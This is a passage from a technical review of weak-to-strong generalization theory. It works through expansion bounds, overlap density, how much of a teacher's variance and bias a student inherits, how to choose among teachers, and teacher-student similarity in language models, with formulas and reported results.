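With more than two labels, the right-hand side is an upper bound. Only *u* is hard to know, and expansion puts a floor under it. For a fully robust student the argument goes as follows:

1. Let *g* be the share of the correctly labelled examples on which the student is right. By robustness, it gives all their neighbours of the same class the correct answer too.
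2. By expansion, these neighbours include at least a share *cg* of the mislabelled examples. So *u* is at least *cg*.
3. The theorem requires *d* to be at most (1 − *a* + 3*ca*)/4. A little algebra shows that *g* is then at least 3/4, so *u* is at least 3*c*/4.
4. Put this into the formula for the student's error, and the result is *d* + *a*(1 − 1.5*c*).

A real student will not be robust everywhere. If it fails to be robust on a share *r* of the examples, the full bound for pseudolabel correction is

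student error ≤ *d* + *a*(1 − 1.5*c*) + *r* × 2*a*/(1 − 2*a*)

The requirement in step 3 then applies to the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust, and *q* must be below 0.75(1 − 2*a*). If *c* were zero and the student fully robust, the bound would be *d* + *a*, which holds for any student. Expansion lowers the bound by 1.5*ca*. The student provably improves on its teacher when 1.5*ca* exceeds the sum of *d* and the robustness term.

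Disagreement with the teacher makes this bound worse, whereas misfit improved the bounds for squared error. The two results are compatible because expansion already guarantees a certain number of corrections here, and any further disagreement might be on examples the teacher labelled correctly and the student gets wrong.

The bound also limits what an exact copy of the teacher can look like. A copy has *d* = 0 and an error of *a*, so the bound becomes

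*a* ≤ *a*(1 − 1.5*c*) + *r* × 2*a*/(1 − 2*a*)

which rearranges to *r* ≥ 0.75*c*(1 − 2*a*). If the teacher is wrong on 10% of the examples and expansion is 0.3, a student that copies it must be non-robust on at least 18% of them. (The theorem covers only students with *r* up to about 25% in this case, but a copy above that limit is above 18% anyway.)

The 18% figure is conservative. If a copy is robust at a correctly labelled example, it must give that example and its neighbours the same label, so no neighbour of the same class can be mislabelled. The set of all such examples therefore does not expand at all, which the definition allows only if the set is no larger than *q*. With *q* = 0.5, a copy must be non-robust on at least half of the correctly labelled examples, or 45% of all examples.

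One can estimate *r* without true labels by paraphrasing inputs and counting how often the student changes its answer. If expansion holds, a student that rarely changes its answer cannot be a copy of the teacher. Expansion fails when mislabelled examples have only mislabelled neighbours, and then even a perfectly robust student can copy all the teacher's errors.

### Examples without a label

For coverage expansion, the neighbours have to connect the unlabelled examples to the labelled ones. Suppose a robust student is wrong on a share *e* of the unlabelled examples of one class. Those mistakes have neighbours among at least a share *ce* of the correctly labelled examples, where the student must be wrong too and therefore disagrees with the weak labels. Its correct answers have neighbours among at least *c*(1 − *e*) of the mislabelled examples, where being right also means disagreeing. Weighting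 the two groups by their sizes gives

*d* ≥ (1 − *a*)*ce* + *ac*(1 − *e*)

and solving for *e* gives

*e* ≤ (*d* − *ca*) / (*c*(1 − 2*a*))

The full theorem replaces the right-hand side with *q* if *q* is larger, because the expansion condition does not apply to small sets. It then adds (1 + *a*/(1 − 2*a*)) times the share of unlabelled examples on which the student is not robust. The theorem applies only if the sum of that share and *d* is below *c*(1 − *q* − *a*).

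The theorem's bound is tighter because it assumes that unlabelled examples have mislabelled neighbours. If they do, even a perfect student must disagree with some of the weak labels, so less of the observed disagreement has to come from mistakes. Lang and colleagues also prove a much looser bound, *d*/(*c*(1 − *a*)), without this assumption.

Co-training is a special case in which the neighbours of a web page are all pages with the same text, whatever the wording of the links to them. A classifier that uses only the page text is then automatically robust, and Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption makes *c* equal to 1. The bound becomes (*d* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*), which is their result.

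### The measured values

Lang and colleagues report the following for the SentenceBERT student on the reviews that the rule labelled. The simple bound is the formula above with *r* = 0. They get the tighter bound by replacing the three-quarters in step 3 with the student's own accuracy and solving for that accuracy.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error *a* | 0.11 | 0.33 |
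| Expansion *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement *d* | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Simple bound | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, both bounds are below the teacher's error, so they predict an improvement, and the student did improve. On positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, so it does not predict an improvement, and the student's error was slightly higher than the teacher's. However, the actual errors in the table are from the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of these positive reviews and the teacher on 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. "No correction" therefore fairly describes the worst run, but the average run was about level with the teacher or slightly better.

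For unlabelled reviews, expansion towards correctly labelled and towards mislabelled examples can differ, and a more general version of the theorem allows for this.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabelled | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's actual error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are below 0.5, the error rate of guessing. Without the assumption about mislabelled neighbours, the same measurements would give bounds of about 0.84 and 0.58.

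All of these values leave out the robustness term, which Lang and colleagues set aside to concentrate on expansion. For labelled negative reviews, the simple bound stops showing an improvement once the student is non-robust on about 7% of examples, and the tighter one at about 26%. For unlabelled negative reviews, the expansion is only 0.16, so the theorem stops applying if the student is non-robust on much more than 2% of them. Without a measurement of robustness, these numbers are better evidence that the data have the right structure than that the guarantee holds.

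*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the theory's error bound to a network that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The bound was 0.32. The network's observed error was 0.17, lower than that of the automatic labels it learned from.

### How to check expansion, and what the check leaves open

A sample of reviews hardly ever contains two that paraphrase each other, so neighbours have to come from somewhere else. Lang and colleagues generated them. For each mislabelled review, they

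1. had a paraphrase model rewrite it with both keywords blocked, which produced a neighbour that the rule leaves unlabelled;
2. had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence of the result so that it contained the correct keyword, which produced a neighbour that the rule labels correctly;
3. used a classifier trained on true labels to reject any rewrite that had changed the sentiment.

They then trained a student and estimated *c* as the share of mislabelled reviews whose generated neighbour the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews that it gets right. Using one neighbour per review makes the estimate conservative, because a review might have other neighbours that the student gets right.

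But *c* is a minimum over many sets, and one student yields only one set. Even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets, and checking them all is a coNP-complete problem, so there is almost certainly no efficient method. Lang and colleagues prove that, for sets a student could produce, an estimate from a sample exceeds the true value by at most an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Finding the worst set in the sample is still intractable, so they trained five students on random subsets of the labelled reviews and took the lowest of the five values.

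The lowest of five values is at least as high as the minimum over the whole hypothesis class, and may be much higher, because training could have produced another student that expands much less. The statistical guarantee is also too weak to help at this scale. Its error term depends on the ratio between the complexity of the hypothesis class and the number of mislabelled examples. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 numbers has a complexity of 769 by the usual measure, and the dataset contains only a few hundred mislabelled reviews in each class.

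The check also needs true labels, both to identify the reviews the rule got wrong and to vet the paraphrases. The same labels could be used to test the student directly. For a perfectly robust student, the check and the direct test give nearly the same result, since the share of mislabelled reviews whose neighbours it gets right equals the share of mislabelled reviews it gets right itself. The agreement between bound and outcome therefore partly results from how the check is constructed. Lang and colleagues present the procedure as evidence that the assumptions can hold in practice, not as a tool for predicting gains.

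The check did distinguish their theory from an earlier one, the self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues. That theorem requires expansion in the opposite direction, from mislabelled to correctly labelled examples, to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). For positive reviews, the measured expansion was 0.32, below the required 0.49. When adapted to partly labelled data, the theorem also requires the teacher to label at least two thirds of the examples.

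Paraphrases work well as neighbours for film reviews because people can easily tell whether a paraphrase has kept the sentiment. Such neighbours are harder to find for tasks beyond human ability.

### From adversarial to average robustness

Robustness as defined above is adversarial, because a single neighbour with a different label violates it. Almost any text has some strange paraphrase that would fool a given classifier, so a real student might not be robust on any text. Yet students improve on their teachers without adversarial training.

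Lang and colleagues therefore relax the definition. A student is η-robust at an input if it gives a different label to at most a share η of the input's neighbours, weighted by probability. If the student labels an input and a random neighbour differently γ of the time on average, then at most γ/η of inputs fail to be η-robust. For example, a student that changes its answer on 2% of paraphrases on average is 0.2-robust on at least 90% of inputs.

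Both bounds hold as before with η-robustness in place of robustness if the data meet a stronger condition, called robust expansion. This condition requires the neighbourhood to stay large after removing any connections that carry up to a share η of the total weight. Suppose a set of correctly labelled reviews has many mislabelled neighbours, but only through very rare paraphrases. A student could give the wrong answer on exactly those paraphrases and still count as η-robust, so it would not have to correct the mislabelled reviews. Robust expansion rules out this case. A higher η makes more inputs count as robust but reduces the expansion that remains.

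The experiment measured plain expansion, though, which applies to the version of the theorem that requires the student to be adversarially robust, and it probably isn't. The more realistic version requires robust expansion, which the paper does not measure.

### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion says that the right neighbours must exist but not what they look like. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, give one answer. They assume that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. This leads to three types of example (ignoring those with neither pattern):

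| Type | Weak labels | Use to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | mostly right | contain nothing about the hard pattern |
| Hard-only | often wrong | contain the hard pattern, but with unreliable labels |
| Overlap | mostly right | show the hard pattern next to a reliable label |

In film reviews, a keyword such as "horrible" could be the easy pattern and a remark about leaving the cinema early the hard one. If a review contains both, the rule labels it negative because of the keyword, and the student can learn that people who leave early tend to dislike the film. It can then classify reviews that mention leaving early but contain none of the rule's keywords. The student learns the hard pattern only from these overlap examples, which contain both patterns, so their number matters much more than the size of the whole dataset.

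Shin and colleagues connect this to expansion by assuming that correctly labelled overlap examples have mislabelled hard-only examples as neighbours. Let *b* be the teacher's error rate on hard-only examples of one class, *d* the student's disagreement with the teacher on them, and *g* the share of correctly labelled overlap examples on which the student is right and robust. The same reasoning as before gives

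student error on hard-only examples ≤ *d* + *b*(1 − 2*cg*)

If the teacher is wrong on 40% of the hard-only examples, the student disagrees with the teacher on 35% of them, *c* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.95, then the student's error on these examples is at most about 14%.

This formula does not include the proportion of overlap examples, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap density. The formula's terms are all rates within a group, so they could be the same whether overlap examples make up 5% or 80% of the data. The claim that more overlap brings more improvement is based on the argument about sample size and experiments.

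### Detecting overlap

Nobody marks examples as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues devised a way to find the overlap examples without any true labels:

1. Sort the examples by the teacher's confidence. Those with low confidence count as hard-only, because the teacher has found nothing in them that it can use.
2. Compare each remaining example with the hard-only ones, by the similarity of their representations. Those that closely resemble some hard-only example count as overlap, and the rest as easy-only.

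Both steps set their threshold with an algorithm that looks for a sudden change in the sorted scores. For data from a simple mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the probability of confusing an overlap example with an easy-only one shrinks exponentially as the hard pattern gets stronger, and grows with noise and the number of dimensions. The first step relies on the teacher having low confidence on hard examples, so it would fail if the teacher were confidently wrong on them.

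The experiments used 19 language datasets, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and a linear classifier on Llama 3 8B as the student. The detected share of overlap examples ranged from about 13% on a dataset of near-paraphrases built by scrambling words to 77% on Amazon product reviews. For each dataset, Shin and colleagues trained students on sets of equal size, varying the share of overlap examples from 0 to 100%. Students trained on a higher share were generally more accurate. Results were similar on nine more datasets, where the teacher was a statistical combination of crude rules and the student was a small neural network.

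The results fell into three regimes. Students could do worse than their teachers when there was little overlap, did about as well or slightly better with a medium amount, and approached the accuracy of training on true labels with a lot. But the regimes also depend on how noisy the detection is, which nobody can observe on real data. If overlap fails to help on a real dataset, too little overlap or too much noise can always explain the failure, so the theory is hard to refute with real-data results.

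Accuracy may also have risen simply because the training labels improved. The detector picks overlap examples from those on which the teacher is confident, so their labels are probably more accurate than average. Replacing other examples with them would therefore reduce label errors.

Experiments with synthetic data can separate the two explanations because the type of each example is known. Shin and colleagues used inputs with 20 easy and 20 hard features, and gave the teacher zeros in place of the hard ones. When they added overlap examples, most of the improvement over the teacher came on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts. Adding easy-only examples instead, whose labels are equally clean, did not improve accuracy on hard-only examples, so clean labels alone are not enough, at least in this setting. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy.

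Detection errors that added hard-only examples to the selection made learning much less efficient, but adding easy-only examples did little harm until they made up about 30% of the selection. After that, the student relied too heavily on the easy features.

Shin and colleagues also used the detector to decide where to collect data. Their algorithm samples from several sources, estimates the overlap in each, and gradually concentrates on the one with the highest estimate while still occasionally trying the others. In a synthetic test with five sources, it increasingly chose the one with 80% overlap. It also beat random sampling on some language datasets, including Amazon reviews. The language test favoured the method, because they had used the same detector to build the two sources, one with 90% overlap and the other with 10%. It therefore doesn't show whether the method can find useful data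 among sources that differ in natural ways.

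## Working out which of the teacher's errors the student inherits

In the coin-flip example, the student could not represent *v*, so it dropped the teacher's error along *v* and kept the error along *u*. Theorists have since extended this analysis to representations with many directions and to teachers whose errors come partly from limited training data. The results help in choosing among several available teachers, a choice that misfit and expansion do not settle.

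A trained teacher makes two kinds of error, variance and bias. Variance is the error from the particular sample of labels it trained on, so a teacher trained on another sample would make different mistakes. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the teacher's predictions over all the samples it could have trained on, for example because its representation lacks something the task needs. For squared error, the two add up to the teacher's total error.

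### Inherited variance

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the variance. The teacher fits a linear layer on its own representation, using *n* true labels with random noise of variance σ². It then labels *N* fresh inputs, and the student fits a linear layer on its own representation to those weak labels. Neither model uses a weight penalty.

The formula depends on how many directions each representation really uses, which is usually far fewer than its nominal size. Let the teacher use *p* directions and the student *s*, and let *k* be the overlap between them. If every pair of directions is either identical or perpendicular, *k* is the number of shared directions. Partly aligned directions count as fractions (the squared cosine of the angle between them). Then

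teacher variance = σ²/(*n* − *p* − 1) × *p*

student variance = σ²/(*n* − *p* − 1) × [*k* + (*s*/*N*)(*p* − *k*)]

If the teacher has 100 directions, the student has 50, they share 20, and there are 5,000 weak labels, then the square bracket is 20 + 0.01 × 80 = 20.8, compared with 100 for the teacher. The student therefore has about a fifth of the teacher's variance, nearly all of it from the 20 shared directions.

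The reasoning behind the formula goes as follows:

1. The noise in the teacher's training labels spreads evenly over its *p* directions. Each one contributes σ²/(*n* − *p* − 1) to the variance on average.
2. Take a direction that both models use. The teacher's error along it gives *N* numbers, one per input, and the student can reproduce all of them from its own features. Training rewards it for matching the weak labels, so it does.
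3. Now take a direction that only the teacher uses. The *N* numbers have no relation to the student's features. The student's outputs on these inputs are confined to *s* of *N* possible dimensions, and a random list of *N* numbers has on average only a share *s*/*N* of its squared length there. With 50 and 5,000, that is 1%.

For the same teacher and student, the table gives the student's variance as a percentage of the teacher's:

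| Weak labels | 1 shared direction | 20 shared | 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 60 | 75 |
| 500 | 10.9 | 28 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 20 | 50 |

More weak labels reduce the student's error only to a floor set by the overlap between the two models. Reducing it further requires a better teacher, trained on more or cleaner true labels. The table starts at one shared direction because the task lies in the overlap if both models can represent it exactly.

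Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for car brands. The student identifies a brand by its logo, and the teacher by the shape of the car. Noise in the teacher's training labels leads it to learn some incorrect associations between shapes and brands, but the student cannot predict the resulting mistakes from logos. These mistakes are not random, but they act like random noise for the student because its features are unrelated to them, as in Blum and Mitchell's two-view setting.

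The formula is exact for Gaussian features. It describes most of the student's error only if variance dominates, meaning both representations can express the task with an error far below σ². For bias, the paper proves only that the student's is at most the teacher's plus the student's own approximation error, which doesn't show that the student has less bias than the teacher.

Dong and colleagues simulated a 200-dimensional teacher and a 100-dimensional student, and the measured errors followed the predictions. When they lowered the label noise to about the size of the approximation errors, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

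They also compared the student with a strong model trained directly on the teacher's *n* true labels, which has variance σ²*s*/(*n* − *s* − 1). With σ² = 1 and *n* = 1,101, that variance is 0.048 in the example above, compared with 0.021 for the student and 0.1 for the teacher, so training on the teacher's output works better than direct training there. But in the simulations with an overlap of 90, the student did better than its teacher and worse than direct training. Even with an overlap of 10, direct training did better than the student once there were enough true labels.

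The evidence from real models is weaker on the role of overlap. Dong and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, using five image networks of different depths as teachers and a CLIP model as the student. Students recovered more of the performance gap when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimension, and when the researchers added noise to the training labels, as a variance account predicts. However, the teacher's and student's features had different lengths, so the researchers matched them with a random rotation before calculating the overlap. A random rotation does not account for how the two models' features correspond, so on average the estimate reflects only the numbers of dimensions involved. The experiment therefore supports the role of dimension and noise more than that of overlap.

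Reducing variance can make errors fall faster as data grow, as well as making them smaller. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies networks whose hidden layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. If variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitable student can always improve faster with more data than the teacher does. In some cases, the student reaches the best possible rate even though the wrong amount of regularization keeps the teacher's variance from shrinking with more data.

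### Bias and what the teacher cannot express

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse the opposite case. They assume enough data that sampling noise in the main directions of each representation is negligible, so the remaining error is mostly bias. They study the prediction gap, which is the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and those of the ceiling model. If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the prediction gap is approximately the student's error.

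For each model they define a matrix *P* that acts on a list of labels for the *N* weakly labelled inputs. It keeps the part of the labels that the model can learn from its main features and removes the rest. A pattern of strength λ in the representation is multiplied by λ/(λ + β), where β measures regularization. With β = 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 91% of its size and one of strength 0.01 keeps 9%. If *y* is the list of true labels, then

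prediction gap ≈ ‖*P*ₛ(*I* − *P*ₜ)*y*‖² / *N*

where *s* stands for the student and *t* for the teacher. The expression (*I* − *P*ₜ)*y* is the part of the true labels that the teacher cannot learn. Multiplying by *P*ₛ keeps whatever the student could have learned of it.

In one of their examples, the true label *y* varies randomly with variance 1. The student has a feature equal to *y*. The teacher's only useful feature is a blend of *y* and an irrelevant quantity ζ, also with variance 1, in which *y* makes up 60% of the variance. The teacher's best prediction is then 0.6*y* + 0.49ζ, so its error has two parts:

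- It underestimates *y* by 40%, which contributes 0.4² = 0.16.
- It includes 0.49ζ, which contributes 0.24.

The teacher's total error is 0.40. The student has no feature that tracks ζ, so it drops ζ and outputs 0.6*y*, with an error of 0.16. It inherits the full underestimate, and more weak labels would not correct it.

The student in this example fits its weak labels almost perfectly. Its representation contains a very large number of faint random features that let it memorize the ζ part on the training inputs. On new inputs, those features take unrelated values and contribute almost nothing. Theorists call this benign overfitting. The expansion argument of Lang and colleagues doesn't cover it, because in that argument a student corrects mistakes by failing to fit them. Benign overfitting is also a reason to measure misfit on new inputs. In this example, the misfit is close to zero on the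 training inputs and 0.24 on new ones, which exactly equals the gain.

Xue and colleagues bound the prediction gap, which depends on the true labels, by the variance of the labels times the square of a metric that does not depend on the labels. The metric is the largest factor by which *P*ₛ(*I* − *P*ₜ) can scale the length of any list of labels. It therefore reflects the worst task for this pair of models, which may not be the actual one. In the example, the bound on the prediction gap is 0.40, no lower than the teacher's own error. A variant of the metric gives 0.16, the true value.

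They tested whether the metric ranks teachers correctly, by fixing the student and varying the teacher:

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | two sets of ethical judgements | linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | the whole model |

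A lower metric went with a lower student error in all three settings. For the fully fine-tuned language models, the rank correlation was still around 0.6 with the least favourable settings (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). Among the smaller teachers, model size was a poor predictor of student error, but the metric still predicted it.

The result for language models has two limitations. Xue and colleagues tuned the metric's settings separately on each dataset and reported the best correlation, which requires knowing the students' true errors. The 0.6 is therefore a better guide than the headline correlations to what someone without labels could expect. The metric also predicts the student's error, not the gain. Good teachers tend to produce good students, so comparing the metric with the teacher's accuracy would be a harder test than comparing it with the teacher's size.

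Dong and colleagues recommend a teacher whose features differ from the student's, while the metric of Xue and colleagues favours one whose features cover as much of the student's as possible. These recommendations seem opposed because Dong and colleagues assume both models can already express the task, so any further overlap only transmits noise. If the teacher can't express part of the task, more overlap may supply the missing part. Ideally, the teacher and student would share all the directions the task needs and no others.

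### The ceiling set by the teacher's blind spots

*What Makes a Strong Model?* treats bias and variance in one framework, for linear models that learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. It includes an exact result on what a student loses because of its teacher's blind spots. Suppose the teacher is the best that its representation allows, and the student has unlimited weak labels. Compared with training on true labels, the student's squared error is higher by

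‖Πₛ(*I* − Πₜ)*F*‖²

Here *F* is the true task, and Πₛ and Πₜ keep only what the student and the teacher, respectively, can represent. This is Xue and colleagues' quantity without regularization. If it is zero, weak labels can in principle be as good as true ones. Otherwise, the gap remains no matter how many weak labels are used.

For example, suppose the task depends on three unrelated features. The teacher can use features 1 and 3, and the student can use features 1 and 2.

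| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Best possible teacher | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Student, weak labels | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Student, true labels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |

The student could have used feature 2, but the weak labels contain no information about it. The student also loses feature 3, which the teacher had right. It therefore ends up worse than its teacher, although it would have done much better with true labels.

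For a student with limited training, the paper bounds how much of the teacher's variance passes on. Gradient descent learns strong directions of the representation quickly and weak ones slowly. The student inherits the teacher's error in full in directions it has already learned. In directions it has barely begun to learn, it inherits at most 4δ² times the teacher's error, where δ is the cut-off below which a direction counts as barely learned. At δ = 0.1, that is at most 4% of the error. Stopping early can therefore help, because the student filters errors in directions that it could represent but has not yet learned.

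The paper also proves that, given enough weak labels, the student has a lower expected error than its teacher. But the proof assumes that the task lies in a few strong directions and that both models can represent everything, which means they have no blind spots. The theorem therefore shows that students remove variance, but it doesn't establish the limit that blind spots place on the student.

For a student trained to convergence without a weight penalty, these results combine as follows:

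| Teacher's error | In directions the student uses | Outside the student's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Inherited | Averages away with more weak labels |
| Bias | Inherited | Averages away with more weak labels |

The rows are the same because weak labels from a single teacher contain no information about which errors another training sample would have changed. Variance and bias still need different remedies. Training the teacher on more true labels also reduces variance, as does averaging several teachers trained on different samples, which Xu and colleagues did. Neither method removes bias that all the teachers share, which requires a teacher with a different representation or true labels for the student.

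### Why the most accurate teacher need not be the best

Li and Cai apply this to the choice among several teachers. For a student that fits an unregularized linear layer,

student error = error when trained on true labels + the part of the teacher's error inside the student's representation

The teacher's own accuracy depends on its whole error, including the part that the student would drop. Suppose again that the student can represent *u* but not *v*, and that the target is a multiple of *u*:

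| | Error along *u* | Error along *v* | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.1 | 2 | 4.01 | 0.01 |
| Teacher B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Teacher B is far more accurate than teacher A, but A produces the better student. Mixing their labels in the proportions that make the mixture most accurate gives A a weight of only 5%, and the student's error is then 0.23, compared with 0.01 when using A alone. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights this way can make the student's error arbitrarily many times larger than the best weights would, after subtracting the error that would remain with true labels. Working out the student's error requires knowing how much of each teacher's error the student can represent, even when the sizes of all the teachers' errors and the correlations between them are known.

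A teacher's accuracy is still informative in less extreme cases. In simulations, the rank correlation between accuracy and the teacher's value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were more structured. The paper uses only synthetic experiments and leaves open how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which teacher will produce the better student. Suppose one teacher's labels lead the student to 0.7*u* and another's lead it to 1.4*u*. If the target is *u*, the first student is better, with an error of 0.09 against 0.16. If the target is 1.2*u*, the second is better, with an error of 0.04 against 0.25. The task is realizable in both cases, so each student's gain over its teacher equals the misfit, which can be calculated without true labels. But the choice also depends on the teachers' errors,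 which the misfit-based rule of Charikar and colleagues takes as given. The teacher with the largest gain may not produce the best student. For example, a teacher with an error of 1 along *u* and 3 along *v* has a gain of 9, but its student has an error of 1, four times that of B's student.

A modest number of true labels is enough to choose how to weight the teachers. Li and Cai show that with *m* teachers and *n* true labels, one can find weights whose expected error exceeds that of the best weights by at most *V*(*m* − 1)/*n*, where *V* bounds the mean square of the labels at any input. With five teachers, 100 labels and *V* = 1, the excess is at most 0.04. The bound does not depend on the size of the student's representation, because the labels only have to determine four independent weights.

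### When a few true labels beat many weak ones

Once true labels are available, one could also train the student on them and ignore the teachers. Li and Cai compare the two options for Gaussian data, assuming that the student can represent the task. Let *R* be the student's error under the best possible weighting of the teachers and σ² the noise in the true labels. If one uses *n* true labels only to choose the weights, the expected error is

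*R* + (σ² + *R*)*k*/(*n* − *k* − 1)

where *k* is now the number of independent weights. If one trains on the true labels alone, the error is at least σ²*D*/*n*. Here *D* is the effective dimension of the task, roughly the number of directions in which *n* labels can separate signal from noise.

With σ² = 1, *R* = 0.2, five teachers (*k* = 4) and *D* held at 200 for simplicity, the errors are:

| True labels | Used to weight the teachers | Used alone (lower bound) |
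|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.225 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.210 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.202 | 0.1 |

Training on weak labels gives lower error than training on true labels when true labels are scarce, because learning four weights is much easier than learning 200 directions. But the error from weak labels never falls below *R*, the bias that no weighting can remove. The advantage ends at about σ²(*D* − *k*)/*R* true labels, which is 980 here, or about 245 if the teachers' shared bias is four times as large.

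Observing *R* requires true labels, so this is a guide to what matters rather than a rule one can apply directly. The comparison also omits hybrid methods, such as training on weak labels first and then using true labels to correct the student's remaining errors.

### Teacher-student similarity in language models

These theories concern linear layers, but they suggest that ordinary language models, too, should improve more as students when their teachers make different mistakes from their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 15 language tasks and all 12 pairings of four teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three students (7 to 9 billion).

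Raw agreement would be a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore use

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, for instance, the similarity would be 0.5. The full version also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each answer. The researchers measured similarity before the student trained on any weak labels.

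The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, so students improved much more on tasks where they differed from their teachers. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The variance explained dropped from about 72% to 12%, so most of the raw relation reflects how far the student's accuracy was from the teacher's to begin with.

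Goel and colleagues also measure improvement against the student's own accuracy before training, whereas the gain defined earlier is measured against the teacher's accuracy. On average, students started at 75.1% and finished at 82.5%, while their teachers scored 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The average gain over the teacher was 3.3 points, or 46% of the performance gap. A student that starts out poor at a task has more room to improve on its initial accuracy, whether or not it overtakes its teacher.

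Goel and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model were right. Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, students answered 71.9% correctly, so they corrected most of the teacher's mistakes that they had the ability to correct. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, students answered 42.2% correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. Some of this may be chance, because two training runs of the same model will also disagree on some yes-or-no questions, and whenever they disagree, one of them is right. But a student that answered correctly wherever either its teacher or the ceiling model did would reach 89.2%, almost 3 points above the usual ceiling.

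The study is correlational. Showing that dissimilarity causes the improvement would require making a teacher less similar to its student without reducing the teacher's accuracy, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in the same group. On two broad sets of difficult questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy, even after the correction for chance. The pattern also held within individual subjects, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

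These comparisons are between models of about equal accuracy, so they don't show that students are becoming more like their weaker teachers. They are more relevant to using several capable models as joint supervisors. If such models increasingly make the same mistakes, averaging their labels removes less of the error and leaves more for the student to inherit.

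## Finding out whether the student already knows the task

The theories so far mostly assume that the student learns the task from the weak labels. Other theories assume that the student learned many tasks in pretraining, including this one, and that the weak labels only select which one to perform. The labels can select the right task even when many of them are wrong, because choosing among known tasks takes far less information than learning a new one.

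### Choosing between two known tasks

Suppose a student can already perform two tasks that always give opposite answers, such as "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?". Before training, both are equally likely to be the intended task. The teacher labels reviews for the first task, but a random 30% of its labels are wrong.

Under the first task, a correct label has a probability of 0.7. Under the second, the same label would be a mistake, with a probability of 0.3. By Bayes's rule, each correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the first task by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and each wrong label divides them by 2.33. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so the average label adds

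0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.34 nats

of evidence, a nat being the unit on this logarithmic scale. A typical set of 20 labels has 14 right and 6 wrong, which makes the odds 2.33⁸, or nearly 900 to 1, in favour of the right task. (About 2% of the time, more than half of the 20 labels are wrong, and the evidence favours the wrong task.)

The student then performs the task as well as pretraining allows, while the teacher is still wrong 30% of the time. Even if the odds were a million to one against the right task at the start, about 41 labels would typically bring them to even. This calculation assumes that the teacher's errors are random. If they follow a pattern that the student also knows, such as "say what this teacher would say", the labels can lead the student to follow that pattern instead.

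### The latent-concept model

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theory of language models by treating the strong model as a mixture of concepts. A concept is a way of answering, such as a persona, and is latent because nobody observes which one produced a given answer. Mathematically, each concept is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the untuned model uses concept *k* with probability α*ₖ*. The true task is one of these concepts.

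The teacher answers from the right concept, but either its answers contain extra random noise or its coefficients are wrong, which makes it biased. The theory also assumes that the concepts' coefficient vectors are perpendicular to one another, and that the teacher's vector is perpendicular to every concept's vector except the right one's, so the teacher's bias never resembles another concept.

In the main example, a strong student model should learn to talk like a pirate from a small teacher model, Falcon-7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the teacher's style without copying its factual errors.

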